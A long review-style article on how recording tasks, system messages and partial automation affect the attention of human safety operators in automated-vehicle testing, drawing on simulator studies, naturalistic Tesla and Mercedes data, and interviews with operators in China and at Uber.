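Participants in Mishler and Chen's experiment were told they were helping to train an automated vehicle, and they pressed a key whenever another vehicle did something dangerous. This is close to tagging in its simplest form, with one key, no categories to choose from and no need to look away.

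Across all three groups, participants flagged 98.7 percent of the dangerous vehicles in the first quarter of the drive and 93.8 percent in the last. An engineer who relied on such a record would miss few events, though more of them late in the drive.

The experiment can't show whether flagging made people watch better or worse, because every group did it. Detection was measured by the key press, so a group that didn't press the key would have produced no data. None of the driving experiments described here compared people who recorded events with people who supervised the same drive without recording. A researcher could make that comparison by having both groups brake for serious hazards while only one also recorded harmless oddities, such as a hesitant turn. Braking would then measure how well each group watched, independently of the recording.

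Air traffic control provides a closer comparison. Pop and colleagues (2012) had people monitor a simulated airspace and added the task of clicking on each aircraft as it entered. According to Mishler and Chen, the added task eliminated the vigilance decrement. Clicking on an aircraft resembles tagging because both involve marking something just seen. But the aircraft were on the display that participants already had to watch, so clicking kept their eyes on it, whereas a tablet on the centre stack draws an operator's eyes away from the road. Participants also marked every aircraft, which gave them steady work even when nothing unusual happened.

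These results suggest that the position of the tagging screen could determine whether marking events helps or harms. An operator who could mark an event without looking away from the windscreen would be in a similar situation to the people clicking on aircraft. A button on the steering wheel nearly allows this, at least for recording the time of an event.

### Messages from the car

Unlike tagging, reading diagnostic messages doesn't require the operator to produce information. Experiments on messages to drivers have mostly tested information about the road ahead, which could help a supervisor directly. The main concern is how people use the attention that a message saves them.

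In *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, Pi-Ruano, Fort and colleagues (2024) had 39 people in France complete two monotonous drives on a simulated motorway. The car controlled its speed and the participants steered, so they had more to do than a test operator. Electronic signs displayed five short texts about roadworks and lanes. One meant that the driver had to take full control, and the five were worded so similarly that drivers had to take in the whole message. In one drive, a voice also read each text aloud.

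With the voice, drivers responded correctly at an average of 158 metres from the sign, compared with 67 metres without it, which is about three seconds earlier at 110 km/h. They were also slightly more accurate. However, the voice started 250 metres before the sign, when the text was still too far away to read, so most of the gain in time came from getting the information sooner. The same could apply in a test car, where an operator would hear a spoken fault message at once but would not see a written one until they next looked at the screen.

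Pi-Ruano and colleagues also argue that the voice kept drivers more alert between messages, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They measured how quickly drivers responded to the brake lights of the car in front. Drivers who had the voice in their first drive responded in about 1.8 seconds in both drives, while those who started without it took about 2.2 seconds at first and 2.1 once the voice was on. Switching the voice on or off made no significant difference to either group. The first group may have been faster to begin with, as the groups already differed in how prone they were to mind-wandering, according to a questionnaire they filled in before driving.

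The brain recordings, available for 31 participants, are also ambiguous. Alpha power, which tends to rise as alertness falls, increased from the first drive to the second among those who started without the voice and stayed level among those who started with it. Pi-Ruano and colleagues interpret this as a lasting benefit of the early messages. But the group whose alpha power rose heard the voice during the second drive, so the messages did not prevent the rise.

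In other experiments, drivers directed the attention they saved to something other than the road. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people supervised a simulated car at 70 mph while searching for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen to their right. They had to steer around stopped vehicles that sometimes blocked the lane. One drive had no spoken information, in another a voice announced the obstacle, and in a third the voice also suggested what to do.

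The messages increased drivers' trust in the car and helped them do better on the touchscreen task. The researchers wanted this because they treated frequent checks of the road as a sign of distrust that hurt performance on the other task. Participants earned points for each letter they found and could win cash, but they lost 15 points for getting too close to a stopped vehicle and 25 for a collision or automatic braking. A fleet, by contrast, would want its test operators to use any spare attention to watch the road.

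Pandey reported a similar shift with vibrations. In a simulated drive, 134 students played the phone game Fruit Ninja while a recorded car journey ran on a screen in front of them. Half wore a device on the upper arm that vibrated in one of five patterns to signal an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal or a closed road. Students who received the vibrations identified an average of 4.33 of the five situations correctly, compared with 3.25 for those who did not. They played the game as well as the other students and did not find the vibrations disruptive.

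They also looked up at the road less often. This is convenient for a passenger in a car that needs no supervision, but it would be dangerous for a test operator, because a system can announce only what it has detected and recognized. In Tempe, the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. If operators had learned to wait for a vibration, they would have looked up less often for the hazards that the software misjudged.

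The improvement in awareness is also limited. Students who had felt a vibration could answer by remembering what its pattern meant, because the screen went blank before they reached the situation it signalled. They never had to take over. They were more likely to answer wrongly when two patterns felt alike, and the roadworks cue did not clearly help them identify roadworks.

Cues can also direct attention to the traffic. In an experiment by Telpaz and colleagues (2017), which Pandey summarises, vibrations in the seat indicated where vehicles were approaching from behind. Drivers still had to look for themselves, but after a takeover request, those given the vibrations checked their mirrors more systematically and handled immediate lane changes better. A useful message for a test operator might likewise indicate the part of the road where the system is performing poorly.

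Some developers and researchers have tried to do this with uncertainty displays, which show how confident the automation is in its own performance. Petersen and colleagues list four studies of such displays. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues cite one of them, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), among other work, for the finding that information about the surroundings or possible failures increases trust. Drivers who trust the system more don't necessarily look at the road at the right moments, and they may look at it less. They also have to look at a gauge on a screen before it can prompt them to look back at the road. A sound that plays only when confidence drops would avoid that glance, but like Pandey's vibrations, it would give no warning when the system is confident and wrong.

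### Sorting the tasks

Three properties of a task help explain why some tasks did harm and others did not: whether it takes the person's eyes off the road, whether it concerns the road, and whether the person chooses when to do it.

| Task in the experiments | Takes the eyes | Concerns the road | Person chooses the timing | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading or typing on a phone | Yes | No | Partly | Slower takeovers |
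| Finding screws by touch | Sometimes | No | Partly | Slower takeovers |
| General-knowledge questions | No | No | No | More hazards detected |
| Questions about the road | Yes, to the roadside | Yes | No | No measurable change |
| Spoken versions of road signs | No | Yes | No | Earlier response to the signs |
| Vibrations about the road ahead | No | Yes | No | More situations identified, fewer looks at the road |

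A test operator's recording tasks can be classified in the same scheme. Their likely effects are inferred from the experiments above, none of which tested these tasks in a test car.

| Recording task | Takes the eyes | Concerns the road | Operator chooses the timing | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touch tag | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes | Hazards missed during the look, with an uncertain gain in alertness |
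| Spoken tag | No | Yes | Yes | Little harm and perhaps some gain |
| Tag prompted on a screen | Yes | Yes, but the event is over | Only until the prompt expires | More harm than a touch tag made at a quiet moment |
| Reading system messages | Yes, repeatedly | Only as the system perceives it | Partly | Harm that grows with the number of looks |

The evidence is strongest against tasks that draw the eyes away from the road. They slowed takeovers in both field tests, and questions that required a visual search lacked the benefit of other questions. Occupied hands also matter, as the task with the screws showed, so a spoken tag has an advantage over a button even if the operator can find the button without looking.

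Whether a task concerns the road seems to matter less than expected. Participants did better with general-knowledge questions than with questions about the road, but only the road questions required a search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question's subject. Nobody in these experiments answered a question about something they had already seen on the road, as an operator does when making a spoken tag. Adding that condition to Mishler and Chen's design would be a simple way to test the most promising form of tagging.

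The importance of timing is mainly an inference, because none of the experiments compared people who chose when to do a task with people who had to do it on demand. The shorter glances at higher speed, and the extra ones before a curve, suggest that people time their tasks sensibly when they can see difficulty coming. But an operator who waits has to remember the event until the road is quiet, and Helton and Russell's participants watched less well when they had something to remember. An operator who could record the time of an event by pressing a button or saying one word, and describe it once parked, would have much less to remember.

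## Observation of drivers using partial automation on public roads

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the second task and often decided when it began. Drivers on public roads decide both for themselves, so observing them can show whether people pick good moments to look away from the road while the car drives itself. The drivers in the studies below did not record events for engineers, but some touched a screen in the middle of the dashboard while the car drove itself, which is the closest behavior to touch tagging that these studies measured.

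### Longer looks at the centre screen

In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) analysed data collected between October 2021 and January 2022 from more than 100 cars in Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet. Employees used the cars for test procedures as well as transfers and leisure trips. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes, and the car logged its speed, steering angle and level of automation, along with each touch on the centre screen.

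The researchers grouped the touches into sequences, each of which ended once the driver had not touched the screen for more than ten seconds. They excluded sequences in which the car stood still, the automation changed, or a passenger seat belt was fastened. That left 10,139 sequences from people who were apparently driving alone. Drivers used no automation in 8,655 of these and adaptive cruise control, which managed the speed and the distance to the car ahead, in 770. In the other 714 they used partial automation, with the car also keeping itself in its lane.

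| | Manual driving | Cruise control | Cruise control and lane centring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical average look at the screen | 1.25 seconds | 1.39 seconds | 1.51 seconds |
| Change from manual driving | – | +12% | +20% |
| Sequences with a look longer than 2 seconds | 28% | 52% | 59% |
| Odds of such a look, relative to manual driving | 1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Ebel and colleagues report the percentage changes and the odds. The seconds and the shares of sequences follow from the coefficients of their models and describe a typical trip. The odds of a sequence containing a long look were 3.6 times as high, but the share of such sequences roughly doubled, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

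Elsewhere in the paper, Ebel and colleagues give the difference between manual driving and partial automation as 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.26 in the table. The larger figure is probably a plain average, which a few very long looks can raise. Ebel and colleagues did not report how many times drivers looked at the screen in each sequence, so the total time spent looking away may have risen by more or less than a fifth.

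More than half the increase in the average look came with cruise control alone, when drivers still had to steer. Steering seems to have mattered most in fast bends. The next table, also calculated from the model's coefficients, shows how often a sequence included a look longer than two seconds.

| Road and speed | Manual driving | Cruise control and lane centring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight, up to 50 km/h | 37% | 61% |
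| Straight, 50 to 100 km/h | 29% | 65% |
| Straight, over 100 km/h | 25% | 52% |
| Curved, up to 50 km/h | 27% | 37% |
| Curved, 50 to 100 km/h | 17% | 43% |
| Curved, over 100 km/h | 9% | 65% |

Drivers without automation became more careful as the road became harder to drive, much like the drivers on the test tracks. With partial automation, most of that caution disappeared in fast bends. The 65 percent figure for those bends is imprecise because some combinations had only 30 to 50 sequences, and the difference in slow bends was not statistically significant. The pattern is plausible, though, because a car that stays in its lane by itself gives the driver no cue to look up.

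Drivers also used the screen differently under partial automation. The odds that they used a map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, and the odds that they used a list were 1.6 times as high, but the odds that they pressed an ordinary button did not change. Maps and lists require more looking than buttons, and the models of glance length did not control for which of these the driver was using. Some of the longer glances may therefore be due to harder tasks rather than less caution. Tagging an event by touch is similar to pressing a button, so automation might lengthen the glances it requires less than these averages suggest.

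Even a small increase could matter. With the 1.2-second response margin from the low end of the Tempe calculation, a look of 1.25 seconds leaves the operator exposed for 0.05 seconds, and a look of 1.51 seconds for 0.31 seconds. Both are far below the three seconds assumed per tag in the earlier estimate. The long looks are more worrying, although a sequence could include up to 41 touches, which gave the driver more chances to look for too long than a tag of one or two touches would.

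These drivers resemble test operators more than most research participants do, because they knew the cars well and held a prototype driver's licence. Ebel and colleagues point out that experienced drivers tend to divide their attention better, but that other researchers found people used to driver assistance were more likely to take on other tasks while using it. A developer could find out which effect is stronger in its own operators with the same method, which needs only a log of touches and a camera that tracks the eyes.

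### Looking away and still taking over in time

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached the more reassuring conclusion that drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, remained vigilant enough to supervise it. The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them.

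Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower count of 8,682 situations over 323,384 miles. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 percent of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.9 percent fell under "other", and no driver responded slowly or missed the problem.

These totals imply about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, with a disengagement every six miles and a tricky situation every 13. The Munich test car disengaged about every five miles, so the Tesla drivers had nearly as much practice at taking over as the operator of an immature ADS. But situations that come up every 13 miles can't all have been dangerous, and a driver who handles thousands of ordinary ones may still miss a rare one. Even if every situation were an independent test, no misses in about 8,700 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up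 to about one in 2,900.

How the researchers selected the situations is a more serious problem. They started from disengagements, so a driver who overlooked a hazard and did nothing, without any harm resulting, would not appear in the data. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* also argued that the results fell well short of proving that concerns about Autopilot were unfounded.

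Another MIT team studied drivers' glances around the moment they switched Autopilot off. *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) found that off-road glances tended to be longer with Autopilot on. According to Ebel and colleagues' summary, the difference was largest for glances down and towards the centre stack, and the average glance was 0.3 seconds longer. A follow-up, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, used data from 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. ScienceAlert reported that 22 percent of the glances exceeded two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 percent with it off.

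Ebel and colleagues put this increase at 425 percent and compare it with one of 263 percent in their own data. Morando's team counted the share of glances that were long, while the Mercedes figure is the rise in the odds that a sequence of glances included a long one. Both figures are increases, but because they measure different things, the gap between them is little evidence of whether Tesla drivers behave worse than Mercedes employees.

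The two MIT findings can be reconciled because Fridman and colleagues studied whether drivers were ready when the driving became difficult, while Morando and colleagues studied where drivers looked when it wasn't. A driver who sees a junction coming can look up well before it and still look at the screen for three seconds on an empty stretch of road. Morando's earlier paper, *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, found that where drivers looked depended closely on circumstances such as whether they were following another car and how light it was.

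So drivers seem to time their glances away from the road, and they take over before many of the problems they can foresee. Neither study tested a hazard that appears without warning, like the pedestrian in Tempe or the obstacle on Volvo's test track. A test operator also gains less from good timing than these drivers did, because events worth tagging tend to happen in difficult places.

### Responses that slow during the drive

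*Visual attention and steering wheel control* examines whether inattention builds up with time on Autopilot, based on observations of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Drivers glanced down and towards the centre stack more often immediately after switching Autopilot on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. This looks more like a decision to hand over the work than like fatigue.

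Fatigue or boredom may also reduce drivers' attention. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on the road, both manually and with partial automation. The drivers also did a detection task, and the researchers compared their response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance on the task declined over time, and more so under partial automation, which agrees with the Texas simulator experiments.

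Responses were slowest in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between the cars to the design of their displays and controls. That is plausible, but the four cars differed in many other ways, including how well their automation drove. If the explanation is right, operators in two fleets could have the same duties but respond at different speeds because their cars have different screens.

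The detection task is itself a secondary task. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the standard version, in which a person responds to a light, a sound or a vibration every three to five seconds. That is 720 to 1,200 responses an hour, compared with six for an operator who tags an event every ten minutes. Responding this often might keep drivers more alert, in which case the decline would be greater without the task. Or drivers might neglect the signals to keep watching the road, and would still respond quickly to a pedestrian. The slower responses show that the drivers' attention changed in some way, but they don't show how many hazards the drivers would have missed.

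Researchers also disagree about what a slow response means. Vasta and Biondi treat it as a sign of higher mental workload, but note that an earlier on-road study attributed a similar decline to lower workload. Biondi and colleagues interpreted the slow responses in their study as a loss of vigilance. Results from the task therefore can't show whether the overload or underload theory is correct.

Vasta and Biondi combined the results of 41 studies, 19 on the road and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers using partial automation were more likely than manual drivers to look away from the road ahead and to do other things, but their mental workload did not differ. The usual explanation for looking away is that automation leaves drivers with spare capacity, and a lower workload would have supported it. Perhaps drivers use that capacity for other activities, which would keep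 their total workload about the same. Some of the studies found lower workload under automation and at least one found higher, so the average may hide real differences between roads and systems.

Not every study found that drivers spent more time looking away. Vasta and Biondi cite one by Gaspar and Carney in which glances at the touchscreen became slightly longer but the total time spent looking away from the road did not increase. Drivers can take fewer, longer looks, but this is worse for detecting hazards, as the earlier estimate of exposure showed.

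### A pink bear on Interstate 70

Looking at the road is only useful if the driver takes in what is there. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, tested whether drivers do so in *Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021). The researchers mounted an oversized pink teddy bear in a high-visibility jacket on the back of a car that overtook each participant three times during an hour's drive in Maryland. Each time, the bear stayed in view for about 30 seconds, two or three car lengths ahead. Afterwards, the researchers asked the drivers whether they had seen anything odd and, if so, how often.

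Of the 31 drivers, seven remembered the bear and how many times it had appeared. Another 16 remembered the bear but not the right number, and eight did not remember it. Nearly all the drivers who regularly used partial automation and had it on during the drive remembered the bear. Drivers new to it who had it on did worst, and those who drove the same car without it came in between.

Mueller and colleagues concluded that automation can help people notice more once they are familiar with it. Their design can't fully support this, because no group of experienced users drove with the automation off. The experienced users might have been more observant drivers even without automation. The groups were also small, with 10 or 11 people each. The finding about newcomers is better supported, because the two groups of newcomers differed mainly in whether the automation was on.

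While the bear was in view, drivers who missed it spent 77 percent of the time looking at the centre of the road ahead, compared with 70 percent for drivers who remembered everything. Those who remembered everything spent more time looking towards the sides, 13 percent compared with 6. Like the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view, the drivers who missed the bear would have looked attentive to anyone checking their gaze on camera.

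Looking around more helps drivers when something relevant is at the side of the road, but looking at advertisements takes up time. In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), 27 people drove past roadside billboards in a simulator. With partial automation, they looked at more of the billboards and recognised more of them in a surprise test. The researchers think this attention to the roadside makes people worse supervisors, though they did not test how well participants detected hazards or took over.

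The bear is similar to something a test operator might tag as of interest outside the car, so the results are also relevant to when operators should record events. Of the 23 drivers who remembered seeing the bear, 16 could not say how often they had seen it. An operator looking for events should do better, since these drivers didn't know they would be asked. Still, an operator who leaves all the recording until the end of a drive will probably forget some events or merge them, which is another reason to mark the time of each event immediately.

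### What a month of practice changed

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), researchers from IIHS and MIT followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. After half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, each received a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention reminders.

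The car monitored attention by detecting whether the driver's hands moved the steering wheel, and did not use its cabin camera for this. The first reminder was a silent message on the centre display to apply slight force to the wheel, along with a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the car sounded tones, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

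Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from an estimated 262 per 1,000 miles to 331, or about one every three miles, while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 per 1,000 miles to 1.5. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 percentage points, the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, and the share with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 points. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the reminders escalated.

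They also say that people learned to respond more quickly, but the evidence for this is mixed. First-stage reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put one back in the fourth week (2.8 seconds) as in the first. Drivers clearly did start taking their hands off again sooner afterwards, by about a second at the end of the month. They had become efficient at satisfying the sensor, and sometimes used a knee to do it.

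The reminders were meant to restore drivers' attention, but they drew their eyes to a screen. In the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time and at the display 12 percent. During the reminder, they looked at the road 56 percent of the time and at the display 32 percent. The average reminder lasted 3.1 seconds, so each one reduced the time drivers spent watching the road by roughly 0.6 seconds. A diagnostic message about a software fault would probably have the same effect, especially if the operator had to read it before knowing whether it mattered.

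Drivers differed greatly: one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and ten of the 14 had none. The study covers only the seconds around each reminder, so it can't show how attention changed over whole trips. It also can't show whether the behaviour of the fourth week lasted. For about a third of the first-stage reminders, the video did not show clearly where the driver was looking.

Experience therefore seems helpful in the bear study and harmful in this one, but both results may be right. The researcher Mica Endsley drove a Tesla for six months and reported that she had more attention to spare and knew more about the road around her, but also that the system enabled bad habits. Practice frees attention, and how the driver uses it depends on the temptations in the car and on who is checking. A test operator has a supervisor and a duty to watch, but may also have a tablet that could take up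 the spare attention.

### Tasks that drivers choose and tasks that operators are given

Most of these drivers had some choice about using the automation. The Tesla owners had bought it, and Mueller and colleagues removed five people from the bear study because they kept switching it off. The remaining drivers in these studies are probably more comfortable with automation than the average driver. Test operators can't switch the system off whenever they feel uneasy, and their unease might keep them more watchful.

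None of the studies measured crash rates. They measured glances, response times, reminders and memories, and relied on earlier research to link these to crash risk. Glances away from the road of more than two seconds are associated with a higher risk of crashing, but the size of that risk could differ under partial automation. The car brakes and steers for many hazards while the driver looks away, but fails at others that an attentive driver would have handled easily. The balance between these two kinds of hazard is probably different again with an immature ADS.

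The drivers also chose their own tasks and could put off a map search, drop it halfway or never begin it. The better results from the Mercedes and MIT data depend partly on that freedom. An operator has to tag what happens, so the number of looks at the screen depends on the events and the developer's instructions rather than on temptation. The frequencies in these studies are therefore a poor guide to how often operators in test fleets look at the screen. The lengths of the looks should be a better guide, because a person needs about the same time to find and touch an icon on a map as on a tagging screen.

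## What test operators report about the job

How often a test operator looks at a tagging screen depends partly on what the employer wants recorded and how it treats people who make mistakes. Operators can explain these influences, which can't be learned from camera footage or touch logs. But their accounts are limited because people forget things and can't report hazards they didn't notice.

The largest set of accounts comes from China, where Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 test operators for *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023). Two of the researchers first watched operators at work. The interviews were held remotely between March and July 2022 and lasted about an hour each. The participants had supervised test cars on urban roads for between six months and five and a half years, at eight companies. Nine had left the job by the time they were interviewed.

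### What the companies asked for

The companies hired people mainly for their driving experience, quick responses and good driving habits. Participants had driven professionally for an average of 6.8 years, and 24 of the 26 had no technical background. Their training lasted from a few weeks to several months, and one participant said about half the group had failed the exams.

Companies at the time commonly judged operators on distance driven, hours worked and, above all, accident rate. These criteria did not include the number or quality of the events an operator recorded. There is therefore no evidence in the interviews that operators had to meet a quota of tags, although an individual company might have set one.

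Some operators worked alone, and others had one or more engineers in the car. Depending on the company, an operator might also record data, help with debugging or maintain hardware. Chu and colleagues don't report how many participants recorded data, what equipment they used, or whether the car was moving at the time. The study is evidence that the person in the driver's seat sometimes records data at companies other than Uber, but not of how recording affects their attention to the road.

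Having an engineer in the car doesn't always free the operator from technical work. One participant said that the engineer was often too busy to do everything, and had taught them some code so they could help adjust the software, search the database and fix bugs. The participant did not say whether they did this work while the car was parked or moving. It would be harmless in a parked car, but in a moving car it would be a much heavier secondary task than pressing a button.

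### Taking over as a way of recording

A car logs each takeover, and engineers use the log to look for defects. Operators in China therefore had to consider data quality as well as safety when deciding whether to take over, and the two can require different timing.

One operator's company wanted its staff to be "less sensitive to takeovers", because an operator who takes over at the first sign of trouble never finds out what the car would have done. At another company, a manager insisted that operators take over promptly and not test the car's limits. A third operator admitted to occasionally letting the car continue out of curiosity when it behaved strangely on an empty road, despite knowing they shouldn't.

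The Volvo experiments suggested that waiting to see what the car will do can use up the time an operator has to respond, just as looking at a tablet can. An operator who is waiting is at least watching the road and may react faster than one looking up from a screen. But unlike an operator who looks at a screen for too long, one who takes over late may be following instructions rather than making a mistake.

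Tesla seems to have trained a team of test drivers, called Project Rodeo, to push its partial automation to the limit, which in this case meant a crash, according to The Drive, which relayed a 2024 investigation by Business Insider. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* found that Uber's materials left it somewhat unclear when a driver should take control.

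The operators in China said they would ignore the company's preferences in an emergency. Twenty-one of the 26 would rather take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct, and one said that having been wrong many times would not change this. This preference could lead to over-cautious disengagements like the six that an expert identified in Munich, and it doesn't show that the operators would take over in time. An operator who fully intends to intervene may realise too late that they need to, as many of the Volvo drivers who crashed did.

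These differences matter to the engineers who use the records. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine engineers, testers, managers and other specialists at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees evaluated systems using measures that included interventions, collisions, comfort and the range of scenarios tested. But the same number of interventions could indicate a better car at a company that wants operators to take over early than at one that wants them to take over late. An operator's explanation would help engineers compare the two, but the operator can wait until after the drive to give it.

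### Explaining faults to engineers

Operators may notice a fault and still not report it well. One of Chu and colleagues' participants described feeling satisfied when a problem was fixed a few days after they reported it. Another had reported the same fault at the same intersection several times, without result, and felt ignored. A third didn't share guesses about faults until absolutely certain, for fear of being wrong in front of professional engineers.

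An operator in either of the last two positions might report less over time, even if the car drove no better. A one-touch tag could help, because it lets the operator mark that something happened without having to explain it and risk looking foolish.

The operators' explanations call for some caution. When the researchers asked how the technology worked, most operators talked about hardware such as radar and cameras, and they tended to suspect a hardware fault before a software one. If they had to choose a cause on a tagging screen, they would probably blame the sensors too often. In the Tempe crash, no operator could have told from the driver's seat that the software had misclassified Elaine Herzberg.

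Operators can report what they saw and why they took over much more reliably than they can diagnose what went wrong. Leaving the diagnosis to someone with the logs would make the records more accurate and give the operator less to do on the road.

Software updates make both parts of the job harder. Operators said that engineers gave them only a rough idea of what had changed, so they had to discover new faults in traffic. One operator almost hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had just debugged remotely and declared fixed. Operators therefore probably have the most to record on the first drives after an update, when they know least about how the car will behave and need to watch it most closely.

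### How blame can change the record

Chinese traffic law at the time did not treat the automated car as a responsible party, so the operator was legally responsible even while the system was driving. If the car broke a traffic law, the operator lost points from their driving licence. One participant said the company paid some compensation but could not restore the points. Eight said they would face punishment or even dismissal over an accident, and two thirds considered their company's way of assigning responsibility unfair.

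One operator described having no safe choice in the last moment before a crash, because taking over could mean sharing the blame for what follows, while not taking over would mean failing to do the job. Another said their company might reduce an operator's responsibility for a crash in automated mode, but not if the operator had been distracted, for example by drinking water or using a phone. No participant discussed how a company would treat an operator who had been recording an event at its request.

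Operators who expect blame have reasons to record events in ways that protect themselves. They might attribute a takeover to the car when they were simply nervous, or leave out a near miss they noticed late. This is an inference, since nobody in the study admitted to doing either. But some participants took over because the car's driving embarrassed them in front of other road users and they wanted to hide its shortcomings, a motive the car's log would not show.

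### Recording alone at Uber

Journalists have interviewed people who worked under both of Uber's crew arrangements. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) draws on conversations with nine operators, plus managers and trainers. It describes two-person crews in which the driver ideally called out obstacles and signs, and the colleague checked on a laptop whether the system had detected them. If something went wrong, the driver could take over while the colleague wrote it up.

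The NTSB's investigators listed calling out road signs among the passenger's duties, so practice may have varied between crews. If drivers did the calling, recording gave them a spoken task about the road, which left their eyes and hands free. The experiments with added tasks suggest such a task should do little harm and might help. In that case, when Uber took the colleague away, the driver lost both a second person watching the road and a reason to keep naming what was ahead.

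After the change to lone operators in the autumn of 2017, the operator entered feedback during the drive with buttons on the tablet. Jonathan Barentine, who trained Uber's operators and had to prepare them to work alone, told Wired that a solo driver would typically test only more mature software, partly because it needed fewer takeovers.

Uber described the change differently soon after the crash. A spokesperson told CityLab (*Former Uber Backup Driver*, 2018) that the second person's task had been to annotate each intervention with what was happening around the car. The spokesperson said the company had found it could do this from the logs after the car returned to base, but did not mention in that statement that operators still tagged events on the road.

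Both descriptions could be accurate. One of Wired's sources was an analyst in Pittsburgh who reviewed incidents that operators had flagged during their drives. Apparently the operator marked an event and someone else worked out the details later. This was less work than writing notes on a laptop, but it still required the driver to look at a screen.

The amount of recording had probably fallen too. CityLab cites March 2017 figures showing an average of 0.67 miles between interventions on one Tempe loop. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph, that is about 30 interventions an hour. A former operator who had worked on the loop where Herzberg died said that an hour or two could pass without a takeover. The table applies the earlier exposure estimate to these figures, again assuming a three-second look for each tag and a response margin of 1.2 seconds.

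| Takeovers to tag | Dangerous seconds an hour | Share of hazards missed through tagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 an hour | 54 | 1.5% |
| 1 an hour | 1.8 | 0.05% |
| 1 every two hours | 0.9 | 0.025% |

The true figures would be higher because operators also tagged events that did not lead to a takeover, and the former operator may have been remembering the quietest drives. But the drop is so large that tagging probably took up little of a typical hour by the end of 2017, which fits the operators' complaints of boredom.

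### Boredom, effort and memory

CityLab spoke to Ryan Kelley, who had left a technical support job to join Uber's test programme in Pittsburgh, and to the former operator from Tempe, who wanted anonymity. Both found it harder to stay focused on the repeated loops than it would be in a taxi or a long-distance truck. Kelley felt his attention fade some hours into a night shift, and the other man described thinking he could look away because the car would react if anything happened.

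Test operators and Uber gave different accounts of breaks. One of the operators, Kelley, said that some managers had pressed him to cover more distance and skip rests. Uber said that operators could stop for 10 to 15 minutes as often as they needed. Wired also reported that managers at the Tempe site allowed breaks as needed, so the pressure may have depended on the manager or the city.

By contrast, 24 of the 26 operators in China said they had to pay much more attention when supervising the vehicle than when driving it themselves. Few said their attention faded during a drive, and some said it improved.

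Working conditions could explain much of this difference. The operators in China usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets where the car often did something unexpected. Some of Wired's interviewees likewise said it had been easier to concentrate in the early days at Uber, when the cars' errors were frequent and dramatic.

The two groups also had different reasons to distort their accounts. Most of those in China still worked as operators, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have wanted to admit neglecting their duty. Both men who spoke to CityLab had an interest in blaming the conditions because Uber had dismissed them. Kelley was dismissed for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputed, and the other man for using a phone in a moving car. Both still placed much of the blame for the crash on the operator in Tempe.

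A summary of interviews by the outsourcing company TaskUs supports the complaint about boredom. Its field operators reported that long waits made it hard to stay alert and that emergencies caused spikes of stress. But their work includes roadside support and helping passengers, so they may not have been watching a road during some of those waits. The summary also omits the number of interviewees.

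The controlled experiments suggest another way to reconcile the accounts. Drivers in the Texas fog experiment found their task demanding and still detected fewer hazards as it went on. An operator who reports concentrating harder than ever may indeed be working hard and still be missing more hazards. One participant in China described the work as "very brain-intensive" and was very tired by the end of the day, which is consistent with effort but doesn't show how well the participant spotted hazards.

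An operator can honestly misremember what he did in the car. On his first day alone in the car in Pittsburgh, Adam Caplinger took a photo at a red light and reported himself for it. Managers then showed him footage of him still typing on his phone after the car had moved off. Uber fired him. He told Wired that he had not remembered the typing and had looked at the phone much more than he realised.

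If Caplinger could forget this after coming forward voluntarily, we can't expect operators to estimate reliably how long they look at a tagging screen. They can report more reliably on things that don't require noticing their own lapses, such as what a manager told them to do or when they began working without a colleague in the next seat. Other staff and company documents can confirm those accounts.

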